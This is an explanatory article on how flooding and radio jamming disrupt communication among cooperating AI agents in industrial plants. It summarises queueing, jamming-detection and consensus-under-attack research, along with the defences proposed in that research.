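# Denial-of-service and jamming attacks on networked AI agents in industry

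## What availability means for cooperating AI agents on an industrial network

An AI agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction from people. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages to do a joint task, such as moving a product through a factory. The task depends on those messages arriving in time. An attacker can halt the joint work without taking over any agent, either by sending the network more traffic than it can handle (flooding) or by drowning its radio signals in interference (jamming). Both are forms of denial of service (DoS), which means attacks that prevent or delay the legitimate use of a system.

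For decades, engineers wrote industrial agents as rules or optimisation routines that negotiated over machines and schedules through fixed protocols. Newer designs are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can interpret instructions and call software tools. The term agentic AI now usually refers to these designs. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 publications on such systems, gathered in September 2025. Three quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only eight reported a system in or close to operational use. The reviewers note that companies may not report working installations in the scientific literature, so the real number in service could be higher.

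### An example plant

In an example plant, three stations surround a conveyor belt. The first puts empty plates on the belt, the second sets wooden blocks on them, and the third inspects the result. Every station has sensors, motors and a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a machine's fixed control logic in cycles of milliseconds. Each station also has an agent above the PLC in the control hierarchy. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the other three, collects their results and controls the belt. All four agents use a language model in an off-site data centre. One human operator refills the block magazines and steps in when the agents get stuck.

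The layout is a simplified version of a line simulated in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026). The simulated line has six stations, mock servers in place of real controllers, and a language model on a workstation in the same laboratory. Each order takes many messages. The orchestrator publishes a command to a broker, which relays messages to their subscribers. The station's agent forwards the command to the language model, along with a snapshot of the plant and a list of the operations that are physically possible at that moment. The model returns a tool call, such as inserting a block. The agent executes it and sends the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a plain-text answer, which goes back to the orchestrator through the broker. The simplest order, five identical blocks on one plate,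 needs at least 18 tool calls. With an orchestrator, the agents finished it in 71 seconds on average, or about four seconds per call.

The broker carries commands, the events that keep the snapshot of the plant up to date, and the lists of permitted operations. An agent cut off from the broker therefore stops receiving tasks, updates on the other stations and the lists of what it may attempt, all at once. Köhle and colleagues call the orchestrator a single point of failure. By the same reasoning the broker is one too, even in their peer-to-peer variant, where the station agents have no orchestrator but still send their messages through the broker. They ran the broker locally and did not test realistic delays or limited bandwidth.

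### Four kinds of link and the speed each needs

Timing is tightest between an agent and the sensors and motors of its machine. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic control loop, in which a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller compares it with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the correction. These loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. *Factory automation*, part of a standard from the mobile-network standards body 3GPP, describes a motion controller that addresses up to about 100 sensors and actuators, each of which must respond within the cycle time.

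A language model that needs seconds per call is too slow for a fast loop of this sort, so factories usually leave the loop to fixed logic in the PLC. The agent sends only a higher-level instruction, such as "insert the block", and the PLC works out the motion. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, calls a machine run by fixed logic an automaton, which is reliable under the conditions its designers foresaw but cannot adapt outside them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Communication Networks*, make the same division after looking at a robotics prototype in which interpreting requests and calling tools accounted for much of the delay. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an exception, an earlier system by the same researchers in which language-model agents read sensors and directly adjusted the actuators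 of an industrial temperature process. Temperature usually changes slowly, so this arrangement is more plausible there than on a robot arm.

Messages between agents can normally take seconds to arrive without causing problems. If each step takes about four seconds, an extra half-second between orchestrator and station hardly matters, but a thirty-second delay would dominate the whole order. A single agent in charge of every station doesn't need this link, and it averaged 163 seconds per order across the simulated tasks, compared with 279 with an orchestrator and 353 for the peer-to-peer group. Message passing explains part of that gap, and competition among the agents for one graphics processor explains some of the rest.

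The link from agent to model also works in seconds, but the agent uses it repeatedly. If each of the 18 tool calls in the simplest order needs its own trip to a remote model, five seconds of added delay per trip lengthens the order by a minute and a half. Köhle and colleagues kept their model on site because network latency and the changing load of a data centre would have distorted their timings, and a factory that rents a model faces both. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) lists unpredictable latency and network failure among the practical barriers to cloud-based models, and suggests that such agents start out as non-critical advisers to the existing control system.

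Agents and people can usually wait minutes for each other. When a block magazine runs empty in the simulation, the agent requests a refill and pauses until the operator confirms. But in an emergency, a person needs an immediate way to stop a machine. NIST notes that the safety systems that bring a process to a safe state are often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure of those controls does not disable them.

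| Link | What travels over it | Time it can usually spare | Who or what normally handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to sensor or machine | Measurements, target values, motion commands | Milliseconds in fast loops, up to minutes in slow ones | Fixed logic in the PLC, with the agent above it |
| Agent to agent | Tasks, results, state of the plant | Seconds | The agents, through a broker |
| Agent to model | Prompts and tool calls | Seconds, many times per order | A model on site or in a data centre |
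| Agent to human | Alarms, approvals, changes of plan | Minutes, except in an emergency | The operator, with separate safety systems for emergencies |

The values in the two middle rows are rough estimates from the simulated line. They would differ in a plant that runs a faster process or asks the model for a plan only once an hour.

### Late, lost and cut off

Availability is the share of time in which a system delivers its service within the task's deadline. If the orchestrator cannot reach the stations by the deadline during 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, its availability for that shift is 95 percent. The same network can have different availability for different tasks. If every message takes two seconds, the network is fully available for a planning request that can wait a minute, but its availability is zero for a control loop with a ten-millisecond deadline, even though no messages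 are lost.

3GPP's *Definitions, symbols and abbreviations*, from a standard for railway communication, defines survival time as the time an application can continue without a message it expects. For example, a PLC might expect a new target value every ten milliseconds and be able to bridge a gap of twenty milliseconds before it stops the motor. If the value arrives after twenty-five milliseconds, the motor has already stopped, just as if the value had never arrived.

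A late message can do more harm than a lost one. Suppose the orchestrator orders the belt to move a plate clockwise, receives no confirmation, and sends the next plate the other way. If the first command then arrives, two plates head for the same spot. Designers guard against this by giving each command an expiry time, so that late commands are discarded. Old information about the plant poses a similar risk. Köhle and colleagues removed the live snapshot from the prompts of their single-agent design and tested it on a conveyor fault in which the belt reported success but the plate did not move. The agent completed the order in two runs out of ten, compared with four with the snapshot, because it could no longer tell a broken belt from its own mistaken idea of where the plate was. A difference of two runs is weak evidence, and the experiment withheld the information entirely, whereas an attack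 might only delay it.

Communication between agents can fail through loss, delay or partition. *Loss* means that a message never arrives, and *delay* means that it arrives later than it should. A *partition* splits the network into groups of agents that cannot reach each other, although communication within each group may work perfectly. Resending a message fixes an occasional loss, but it makes congestion worse and does nothing across a partition. The sender cannot tell at first which failure it faces, because in each case it receives no reply before its waiting time runs out. Its fallback, the behaviour an agent switches to when it loses a link or service, therefore has to be triggered by the missing reply alone.

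Not every message needs the same protection. Li and colleagues give the example of a drone and a ground robot inspecting a wind farm together. Near a suspected fault, a small control update becomes more urgent than the many images that led to it.

### Three agents that settle on one number

An orchestrator is one way to coordinate. Another is consensus, in which agents reach a common value by repeatedly exchanging their own values with their neighbours, meaning the agents they have a direct link to. Suppose the station agents in the plant must settle how many plates to process per hour. From its own data the dispenser agent estimates 24, the assembly agent 12 and the inspection agent 6. In every round each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours:

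xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε · Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is the value of agent i in round k, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is the step size. With ε = ¼ and links between all three agents, the inspection agent adds a quarter of (12 − 6) + (24 − 6) to its 6 and gets 12. The dispenser agent drops from 24 to 16.5, and the assembly agent rises from 12 to 13.5. Whatever one agent gains through a two-way link, the other loses, so the total stays at 42 and the values approach the average, 14. On a fixed network of two-way links where every agent can reach every other, directly or through neighbours, the values always converge to the average if ε is smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Larger steps can make the values overshoot and oscillate.

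| Values of dispenser / assembly / inspection | All three links | No link between dispenser and inspection | Dispenser cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 / 12 / 6 | 24 / 12 / 6 | 24 / 12 / 6 |
| After 1 round | 16.5 / 13.5 / 12 | 21 / 13.5 / 7.5 | 24 / 10.5 / 7.5 |
| After 5 rounds | 14.0 / 14.0 / 14.0 | 16.1 / 14.0 / 11.9 | 24 / 9.1 / 8.9 |

If the link between the dispenser and inspection agents is lost, their information can still travel through the assembly agent, so all three still end up at 14, but more slowly. With every link in place, their values are within one plate of each other after three rounds. Without that link, this takes eleven rounds. If the plant has to fix its pace after five rounds, the agents miss the deadline even though none of them is out of contact.

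Cutting the dispenser's remaining link as well partitions the network. Assembly and inspection settle on 9 plates an hour while the dispenser keeps releasing 24, so 15 surplus plates pile up on the belt every hour. Every agent is following its rule correctly, and more rounds will not help.

The proofs about coordination under jamming concern update rules of this type, but language-model agents seldom coordinate this way. Only three of the 88 publications in the review by Henkel and colleagues gave evidence of negotiation between agents, and the simulated factory's agents hand over work in written messages. Results about agents that exchange numbers may or may not carry over to agents that exchange sentences. Henkel and colleagues also found that most systems, including older ones, showed no ability to keep running when some of their components fail.

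### Why availability often ranks above confidentiality

Information security traditionally has three aims: to keep data secret (confidentiality), to keep it correct (integrity) and to keep systems usable (availability). An office network usually prioritizes the first two, because it can restart a server and a short outage loses only some working time. Availability matters more in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. Outages there often need days or weeks of planning, a reboot may be unacceptable, and even a brief stop can damage equipment or products. NIST describes how a fault in the microwave network that a power company uses to supervise its lines could take a large generator offline, without anyone reading or altering data. The resulting imbalance could then grow into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment.

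OT Security Notes (2026), course notes based on the NIST guide, typically puts availability first, ahead of confidentiality. The guide puts human safety first, followed by protection of the process. This order matters when safety and availability conflict, as when a safety system deliberately shuts down a furnace. Protective measures can also reduce availability. Many older controllers lack the computing power for encryption, and NIST warns that careless use of office security practices can disrupt the timing of the process.

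The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that AI brings significant risks to operational technology, such as models that drift over time or actions that bypass safety processes. They write that owners must manage these risks to keep critical infrastructure available and reliable.

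Ranking availability above confidentiality is harder to justify when agents depend on a remote model, because every prompt can send details of the plant's current state, including its orders and stock, to an outside company. A plant that runs its model on site protects that information and removes one link that an attacker could flood, but it has to provide the computing power itself.

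## How flooding and jamming cut agents off, as network research established from 2005

Flooding can block a command from the orchestrator to a station agent by filling the queues along its route. Where part of the route is wireless, jamming can also block the command by making the radio channel too noisy for the sender to use or the receiver to read.

### A broker that is slow but still running

Brokers, gateways and servers handle messages in turn and hold the rest in memory. Suppose the broker in the example plant can handle 100 messages a second, or one every 10 milliseconds on average. In the simplest queue model, which engineers call M/M/1, the mean time from a message's arrival to its departure is

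T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of messages the broker can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. The share of messages that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t). Both formulas depend only on the spare capacity, μ − λ.

At a load of 50 messages a second, the spare capacity is also 50, so the mean delay is 1/50 of a second, or 20 milliseconds, and 0.7 percent of messages take more than 100 milliseconds. If an attacker adds 45 useless messages a second, the load rises to 95 and the spare capacity falls to 5. The mean delay is then 200 milliseconds, and 61 percent of messages take more than 100 milliseconds.

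| Messages per second | Mean delay | Share over 100 ms | Share over 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 0.7% | practically none |
| 80 | 50 ms | 14% | practically none |
| 95 | 200 ms | 61% | under 0.01% |
| 99 | 1 s | 90% | 14% |
| over 100 | grows without limit | nearly all, in time | nearly all, in time |

At 95 messages a second, the broker is still idle 5% of the time and nothing has crashed. But agents with a 100-millisecond deadline have effectively lost contact, while the flood would barely affect an orchestrator that allows two seconds for an answer.

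The model assumes that messages arrive at random and independently, that handling times vary randomly around their mean, and that a single server with unlimited memory handles messages in order of arrival. It also assumes that the load has lasted long enough for the queue to settle, which takes tens of seconds at 95 messages a second. Real delays can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every message took exactly 10 milliseconds to handle, the mean delay at 95 a second would be about 105 milliseconds instead of 200. Messages that arrive in bursts, for example when many sensors report at once, wait longer. A real broker also has limited memory, so a long flood makes it discard messages as well as delay them.

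Agents can make a flood worse by resending late messages. At a load of 95 messages a second, about 30 of the 50 legitimate messages sent each second miss the 100-millisecond deadline. If the agents resend them all, the load rises to 125, of which the attacker sends only 45. The queue then grows by 25 messages every second, and after a minute a new message waits about 15 seconds. Senders can avoid this by waiting longer after each failed attempt, but they then take longer to recover once the flood ends.

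Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues (2026), in *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems*, simulated what such delays do to a physical process. In their plant, two PLCs control the filling of water bottles on a conveyor belt. They flooded one PLC over Ethernet cable, over a good 5G connection and over a noisy one. The belt ran almost normally on the cable and on good 5G. On noisy 5G, the flood overflowed the queues, radio noise destroyed more messages, and resending lost messages added to the load. Commands to stop and start the belt came late, and the longest flood cut communication completely and caused a spill. The researchers had sized the flood to disturb the process without spilling water, so cable and good 5G may not give similar results under a larger flood.

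A flood can start inside the plant. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, point out that many industrial sensors and gateways ship with default passwords and are hard to update. The Mirai botnet used such insecure devices to launch large distributed attacks. A server that runs a language model also has a queue, and a few requests that need long computation can have the same effect on it as thousands of short messages.

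### Two ways to lose a radio message

Many radios listen before they send, and wait if the channel is busy. Interference can stop a message at the sender, which never finds a clear channel, or at the receiver, which cannot read the signal. Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, measured the two failures separately. The packet send ratio is the share of intended messages that a device transmits. The packet delivery ratio is the share of transmitted messages that the receiver can read.

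They built four types of jammer and tested each against a pair of small wireless sensor nodes less than a metre apart. The table gives results with the jammer at its closest position, for radios that used a fixed noise level to decide whether the channel was busy.

| Jammer type (2005) | Behaviour | Messages the sender got out | Share of those that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Emits a meaningless signal without pause | 1% | 2% |
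| Deceptive | Emits what look like ordinary packets without pause, so that radios keep listening | 0% | none sent |
| Random | Alternates between interference and silence | 70% | 17% |
| Reactive | Stays silent until it detects a transmission, then interferes | 100% | 0% |

Radios that adjust to background noise treated the constant jammer's signal as part of that noise. They still sent 74 percent of their messages, but fewer than one in a hundred of those arrived.

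When Xu and colleagues moved the reactive jammer from about one metre to about 1.4 metres away, more than 99 percent of messages got through. Their nodes were weak and the jammer had the same power as the sender, so these distances are a poor guide to those in a factory. Distance still matters there, however, and a jammer near one station can partition the network by cutting off that station's agent while its neighbours remain in contact.

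Researchers still use the jammer types from 2005. *JamShield* (2025), a jamming detection system for Wi-Fi, used constant, random and reactive jammers in its tests. The types also appear in work on cooperating agents. *A Jamming-resilient Algorithm for Self-triggered Network Coordination* (2016) treats constant jamming as a cause of both failures, and notes that the share of lost packets is hard to predict because it depends on the relative strength of the jamming and legitimate signals and on how well the radios adapt.

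Continuous interference also uses up the attacker's energy, so Cetinkaya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Transmission Protocols for Protection against Jamming Attacks in Multi-Agent Consensus*, expect attackers with limited power to alternate between jamming and rest. If the agents send at predictable times, an attacker can block all communication with very brief bursts at those moments. Because the total interference is small, the average jamming time would not reveal that communication had stopped.

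### Why a low delivery rate does not prove jamming

An agent that receives few or no messages from its neighbours may be in range of a jammer, but a neighbour's battery may instead be flat, or a mobile robot may have driven out of range. Either can reduce the delivery ratio to zero as abruptly as a jammer. *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (2018) adds the case of two devices that are both in range of an access point but cannot hear each other. When both find the channel clear and transmit at the same time, the access point cannot always tell the collision from an attack.

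Ordinary congestion is easier to rule out. Xu and colleagues measured a delivery ratio of about 78 percent when three other nodes were sending as fast as they could, but close to zero under an effective jammer.

Other single measurements also could not detect every type of jammer. A constant jammer produced about the same average signal strength as a busy legitimate sender. Measuring how long a sender waits for a clear channel exposed constant and deceptive jammers but not random or reactive ones. To decide how long a wait was suspicious, the researchers used measured normal waiting times rather than a simple queue model, which leaves out collisions and retransmissions.

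They then combined two measurements. If few messages arrive and the received signal is weak, the neighbour is probably distant or dead. If few messages arrive although the signal is strong, something else is transmitting, and the node reports jamming. In their experiments this rule separated all four jammers from normal operation. It requires every device to send some regular traffic, since otherwise a lack of messages would not indicate a problem, and earlier measurements from a period without interference. It also assumes that each node has several neighbours, whereas a station agent with a single wireless link can measure only one delivery rate.

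Detectors published in 2026 use more detailed radio measurements, partly because signal strength cannot distinguish one type of jamming from another (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026, *CITADEL*). A diagnosis helps an agent choose a remedy. Changing channel may restore contact with a jammed neighbour, but not with one whose battery is flat.

### What each type of network leaves exposed

*A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) distinguishes reactive channel hopping, in which devices switch only after detecting a jammer, from proactive hopping, in which they keep switching whether or not they have detected one. Devices using WirelessHART, a common standard for industrial sensors, hop proactively among up to 15 channels. If interference blocks one of 15 channels and each transmission attempt uses a channel chosen at random, one attempt in 15 fails, and two in a row fail about once in 225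 times. Hopping does not help when interference covers the whole band.

The four main options differ in what an attacker needs and in what fails first.

| Network | Exposure to flooding | Exposure to radio interference |
|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | An attacker needs access to the network, after which shared switches, gateways and brokers can fill | Practically none on the cable |
| Wi-Fi | Floods use up shared radio time as well as queue space | Keeps senders waiting and corrupts messages; other devices in the same unlicensed band can do the same by accident |
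| Channel-hopping sensor network | Low data rates and a shared gateway leave little spare capacity | Narrow interference costs a few attempts, broad interference stops everything |
| Private 5G | Many devices share a base station and a core network | Can come from outside the building; a noisy channel also makes floods worse |

*Análisis de la ciberseguridad en protocolos de comunicación inalámbrica industrial*, a review by Navas Valencia and Becerra Angarita, finds that most wireless technologies serve monitoring and periodic data collection, and only a few are meant for control and automation. In a plant that uses wireless only for monitoring, jamming would leave the agents with an outdated picture of the machines, while the PLCs could keep running them over cable. The review also lists fading, reflections and crowded spectrum as ordinary hazards of radio, all of which reduce the signal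 margin even before an attack.

Private 5G could change this division because its delays may be short enough for control loops. Lenz and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Michaelides and others, write that earlier wireless technologies could not meet the strictest industrial requirements. Once commands to motors and valves travel by radio, interference affects the process directly.

In the bottling plant simulation, a jammer outside the factory needed no password or connection to the network. The belt normally stands still about 55 percent of the time while bottles fill. Under strong interference this rose to 80 percent, because the PLCs followed their safety rule, which closes all valves and stops the belt when sensor readings cease for a set time. Encryption did not help, because an observer outside the building could infer the rhythm of the process from the timing of the transmissions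 alone and use it to time the interference.

The simulation covers one simple process and only the radio part of 5G, at very high frequencies that obstacles block easily. The researchers expect worse effects on other wireless technologies but did not test any. They recommend directional antennas, frequency hopping, and a wider controlled area around the building to keep jammers farther away. They think complete protection would require enclosing the factory in a metal shield.

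### When one 5G slice disturbs another

A 5G operator can divide one physical network into several logical ones, called slices, each with its own performance targets. A factory might put its robots on a slice designed for very short delays and its cameras on an ordinary broadband slice. Slices often share equipment to save money, so a flood on one can use up capacity that another needs.

In *Slice Isolation-as-a-Service*, Abdulghaffar and Matrawy (2026) flooded one broadband slice of a software-based 5G network for a minute and measured the effect on two critical slices under three arrangements.

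| Arrangement of the critical slices | Packets lost during the flood | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|
| Share software and machine with the attacked slice | About 30% | From about 30 ms to peaks of 200 ms |
| Own software, same machine | About 30% | Similar peaks |
| Own software, separate machine | 0% | Steady at about 30 ms |

Separate software made almost no difference because the flood exhausted the machine it ran on, including its processor time and network interfaces. A plant with its own slice may therefore still be affected by someone else's devices, and it cannot tell from the slice's name whether the slice shares a machine.

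Agents that talk through a broker would probably lose more than the 30 percent. Most brokers send messages over TCP, which resends lost packets and slows down when losses continue. In both shared arrangements, TCP traffic fell to practically zero for most of the flood. When the flood ended, one slice released its backlog in a burst well above its normal rate. If the agents' commands have no expiry time, such a burst could trigger a minute's worth of old commands at once.

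The test bed's normal round trip of 30 milliseconds already exceeds the 1 to 10 milliseconds that critical slices are supposed to achieve. The researchers fed the flood directly into the core network because their emulated radio link became unstable under it, so the test does not show that a device could send that much traffic over the air. They report that every 5G component ran on one physical server, which suggests that the "separate machines" were virtual ones. They conclude that full separation preserves 99.999 percent reliability, but each device sent only about 1,200 test packets during a one-minute flood, far too few to detect a loss rate of one packet in 100,000.

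*Integrity Under Siege* (2025) simulates another way to cause overload, in which a false base station steers devices onto a slice with too little capacity for them. When the station moved voice calls onto a slice meant for large numbers of simple sensors, the slice became overloaded after 400 devices and lost nearly half of all packets at 1,000. The sensors that belonged there lost service along with the diverted callers. Running each slice on separate machines would not prevent this overload, because the excess traffic arrives inside the slice.

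Full separation also takes more processor capacity. In the optimisation model that Abdulghaffar and Matrawy used to assign slices to machines, ten slices needed nearly 50% more capacity when the critical ones had their own machines. They propose that operators offer separation as a paid tier, so that only customers with critical traffic pay for it. A factory could buy it for the slice that carries motor commands and leave its planning agents, which can wait seconds for a reply, on shared equipment. The planning agents would then need a sensible fallback for when a flood on the shared machine stops their traffic altogether.

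## Proofs that agents can still coordinate under limited jamming, 2015 to 2025

An agent that has lost contact needs to know how long it may have to wait for the next message. Control theorists have worked this out for agents that exchange numbers. They have proved that these agents can still coordinate as long as the interference, whether from a jammer or a flooded network, stays within stated limits. Most of these proofs assume the attacker can block messages but not change them.

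### Limits on how often an attack starts and how long it lasts

A jammer might follow a regular pattern or strike at random, and a proof that assumes one pattern is of little use against an attacker who chooses another. In their 2015 work on control under denial of service, Claudio De Persis and Pietro Tesi therefore limited only how often attacks start and how long they last, on average.

Proofs that agents can coordinate under limited jamming grew out of research on a single control loop. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013) considers attacks that block measurements sent to the controller or commands sent to the machine. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2014) allows bursts of interference to vary in timing and length, provided that they take up a limited share of the time.

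For any stretch of time of length T, the two limits are

number of bursts that start ≤ η + T / τ_f

total time blocked ≤ κ + T / τ_d

Here τ_f is the average time from the start of one burst to the start of the next, and 1/τ_d is the average share of time in which the link is blocked. The constants η and κ allow for short periods that are worse than average. Suppose a jammer is on for 1.2 seconds out of every 2, or 60 percent of the time. A single burst blocks the link for the full 1.2 seconds, but 60 percent of 1.2 seconds is only 0.72, so the second limit holds only if κ is at least 0.48 seconds.

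The limits on how often jamming bursts start and how long jamming lasts are both needed. *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (2023) explains that an attacker who can start bursts as fast as the devices can send may defeat any control method, even if each burst is very short. An attacker with no limit on duration can leave the jammer on. Both limits are averages, so bursts may occasionally come faster than the devices send. According to *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service: Robust Design* (2016), the limits cover periodic and random jamming as well as jammers that exploit the rules of the radio protocol.

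### Persistency of communication

Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis applied these limits to consensus in *A Jamming-resilient Algorithm for Self-triggered Network Coordination*. An earlier version, from 2015, assumed that all links fail at once, as they would if every agent used the same access point. In the later version, each link is attacked separately and has its own limits.

Their agents use a different rule from the averaging rule shown earlier. Two neighbours compare their values. If the values differ by at least a tolerance ε, the agents move them towards each other at a fixed speed of one unit per second, and then compare again after

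difference / (2 · (dᵢ + dⱼ)) seconds

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours the two agents have. Other neighbours may be pulling on the same values, so the difference can change by at most dᵢ + dⱼ units per second. In the planned time it can shrink by no more than half, and the two agents cannot overshoot each other. If a comparison fails because the link is blocked, both agents stop moving on account of that link and try again after a short retry interval, Δ = ε / (2 · (dᵢ + dⱼ)).

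The link recovers from every attack that satisfies

1/τ_d + Δ/τ_f < 1

This means that the share of time jammed, plus the number of bursts per second times the retry interval, must be below 1.

The second term is there because a clear moment helps only if an agent happens to send during it. An agent that retries every Δ seconds is certain to hit any gap at least that long, but it may miss a shorter one. The proof therefore treats the first Δ seconds after every burst as lost too. In a window of length T, the bursts take up at most κ + T/τ_d. The lost stretches after them take up at most (η + 1 + T/τ_f) · Δ, where the extra 1 covers a burst that was already under way when the window opened. If the two together come to less than T, the window must contain a long enough gap, and a retry falls into it. Solving for T gives the longest possible wait after a failed attempt:

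Φ = (κ + (η + 1) · Δ) / (1 − 1/τ_d − Δ/τ_f)

Senejohnny and colleagues use the term "persistency of communication" to mean that some message always gets through an attacked link within a known time.

The table applies the formula to four regular jamming patterns, with a retry every 0.1 seconds.

| Jamming pattern | Share jammed + bursts per second × retry interval | Clear gap | Guaranteed longest wait | Longest wait this pattern can cause |
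|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s in every 2 s (60%) | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.8 s | 1.9 s | 1.2 s |
| 18 s in every 20 s (90%) | 0.90 + 0.005 = 0.905 | 2 s | 21 s | 18 s |
| 1.8 s in every 2 s (90%) | 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.2 s | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.45 s in every 0.5 s (90%) | 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 | 0.05 s | none | for ever |

Coordination can survive a jammer that is on 90 percent of the time if the bursts are rare enough. The sum shows whether a message is certain to get through, but it is a poor guide to how soon. The second pattern has a lower sum than the third, but its long bursts cause a wait ten times as long.

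In the last pattern, every gap is half as long as the retry interval. The pattern repeats after exactly five retries, so if the first gap falls between two attempts, all later gaps do too. If the jammer started a few hundredths of a second earlier or later, a message might get through every half second. A sum of 1 or more therefore means that an attacker with the right timing can block the link permanently, not that every such attack succeeds. Engineers can restore the guarantee by shortening the retry interval. With a retry every 0.02 seconds, the last pattern gives 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94, but this requires five times as many attempts on a channel that may have little spare capacity.

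If congestion or noise also destroys up to a share β of the messages, the sum plus β must stay below 1. The first pattern would still be tolerable on a link that loses 20 percent of its messages this way, since 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85.

### From one link to the whole group

The proof shows that the whole group agrees by tracking V, half the sum of the squares of all the agents' values. Every successful comparison between neighbours that differ by at least ε lowers V by at least a fixed amount. V cannot fall below zero, so the number of such comparisons is limited, and persistency of communication limits the wait between them. The values therefore stop changing after a finite time, when all neighbours are within ε of each other and any two of n agents differ by less than ε · (n − 1).

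If an attacker permanently blocks some links but the remaining ones connect all the agents, the agents still reach agreement, as they do under the averaging rule. This does not help agents that all communicate through one broker or access point, because one attack there blocks every link at once.

The proof also gives a very loose upper limit on the total time to agreement. Suppose again that the dispenser, assembly and inspection agents start at 24, 12 and 6 plates an hour, with no link between the first and the last. Let ε be 0.6, which makes the retry interval 0.1 seconds, and let the jammer use the first pattern in the table on both links. A step-by-step calculation shows that the agents agree to within about one plate an hour after roughly 15 seconds, compared with 9 seconds without jamming. The general formula guarantees agreement only within two and a quarter hours, because it has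 to cover the worst case, in which every comparison achieves only the minimum and follows the longest possible wait. A plant that needs a guaranteed deadline would have to use the larger figure or find a tighter proof for its own layout.

Senejohnny and colleagues simulated 40 agents and attacked each link independently. On the six links for which they list figures, the jammer was on 45 to 59 percent of the time. But the agents retried about every 0.3 milliseconds, while the jammer's cycles lasted up to 150 milliseconds. This made the second term in the sum almost zero, so the simulation mainly tested the limit on duration.

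### What a predictable schedule gives away

In *On the Impact of Wireless Jamming on the Distributed Secondary Microgrid Control*, Danzi, Stefanović and colleagues (2016) simulated how a jammer can exploit predictable sending times in a small local power grid disconnected from the public network. Six generators supply the grid at 48 volts. Each regulates its own output, which leaves small voltage errors, and the six correct these errors by consensus over Wi-Fi. Every 25 milliseconds, each generator broadcasts its estimates of the average voltage and current, then updates them with those of the other five. An outsider sees a cluster of six messages every 25 milliseconds.

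The simulated jammer was an ordinary Wi-Fi device that measured this rhythm and sent one packet at the start of each cluster. One short burst per round, or 40 a second, makes the second term of the sum 1 (40 bursts a second times 0.025 seconds), so the guarantee fails even though the jammer is silent most of the time.

The jammer disrupted only two of the six generators. Danzi and colleagues reasoned that jamming all six would only delay the correction and would be easy to notice. If the jammer disrupts only two, those two keep their old estimates while the other four continue with new ones.

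In the example of the three plate-making agents, a brief loss of this kind can cause a lasting error. Suppose the inspection agent receives nothing in the first round of the averaging rule and stays at 6, while the other two still hear from it. The total falls from 42 to 36, and the agents settle on 12 plates an hour instead of 14, even if they never lose another message. The rule of Senejohnny and colleagues avoids this because both ends of a blocked link stop together, but both ends must notice the blockage. The generators broadcast without acknowledgements, so a sender could not know who had missed its message.

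The jammed grid settled more than 5 percent away from 48 volts in 8.9 percent of 1,000 simulated runs, and more than 10 percent away in 1.3 percent. In one run it settled at 52.25 volts while the generators still shared the load equally. Too high a voltage can drive current back into some generators and damage them. The grid worked well under interference from an ordinary household Wi-Fi network, so the attacker's timing caused much of the harm.

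As a defence, the researchers spread the six transmissions over 12 of the 25 milliseconds. The share of runs with errors above 5 percent fell from 8.9 to 5.1 percent, and the share with errors above 10 percent fell from 1.3 to 0.1 percent. They judged the improvement inadequate. Each generator still sent at a fixed point in every round, so the schedule was as predictable as before.

### Sending at random moments

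Cetinkaya and colleagues randomized the transmission times. Each agent divides time into intervals of fixed length and sends once in each, at a random moment. The attacker may know the protocol, the interval length, the number of agents and the links between them, but must not know the chosen moment until the agent sends.

This protocol requires a limit only on the duration of jamming, not on the number of bursts, and the jammer may be on for any average share of the time below 100 percent. If an agent sends once every 0.1 seconds and the jammer is on for 90 percent of each interval, each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so the chance that 50 attempts in a row all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The same jammer could block every attempt sent on a fixed schedule. The last pattern in the table would let through about one message a second under this protocol, though it could permanently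 shut out a fixed schedule.

However, a long attack contains many runs of 50 attempts. At ten attempts a second, the first five-second stretch without a message would come after about three minutes on average. An agent that can go two seconds without a message, but not five, would therefore probably have trouble during any attack lasting several minutes.

Cetinkaya and colleagues prove that the agents reach approximate agreement in finite time with probability one, a weaker guarantee than persistency of communication. They cannot give a maximum wait, because any finite number of attempts may fail by chance. An engineer can choose a fixed schedule, which guarantees a maximum wait only if bursts are not too frequent, or a random schedule, which tolerates any number of bursts but has no maximum wait.

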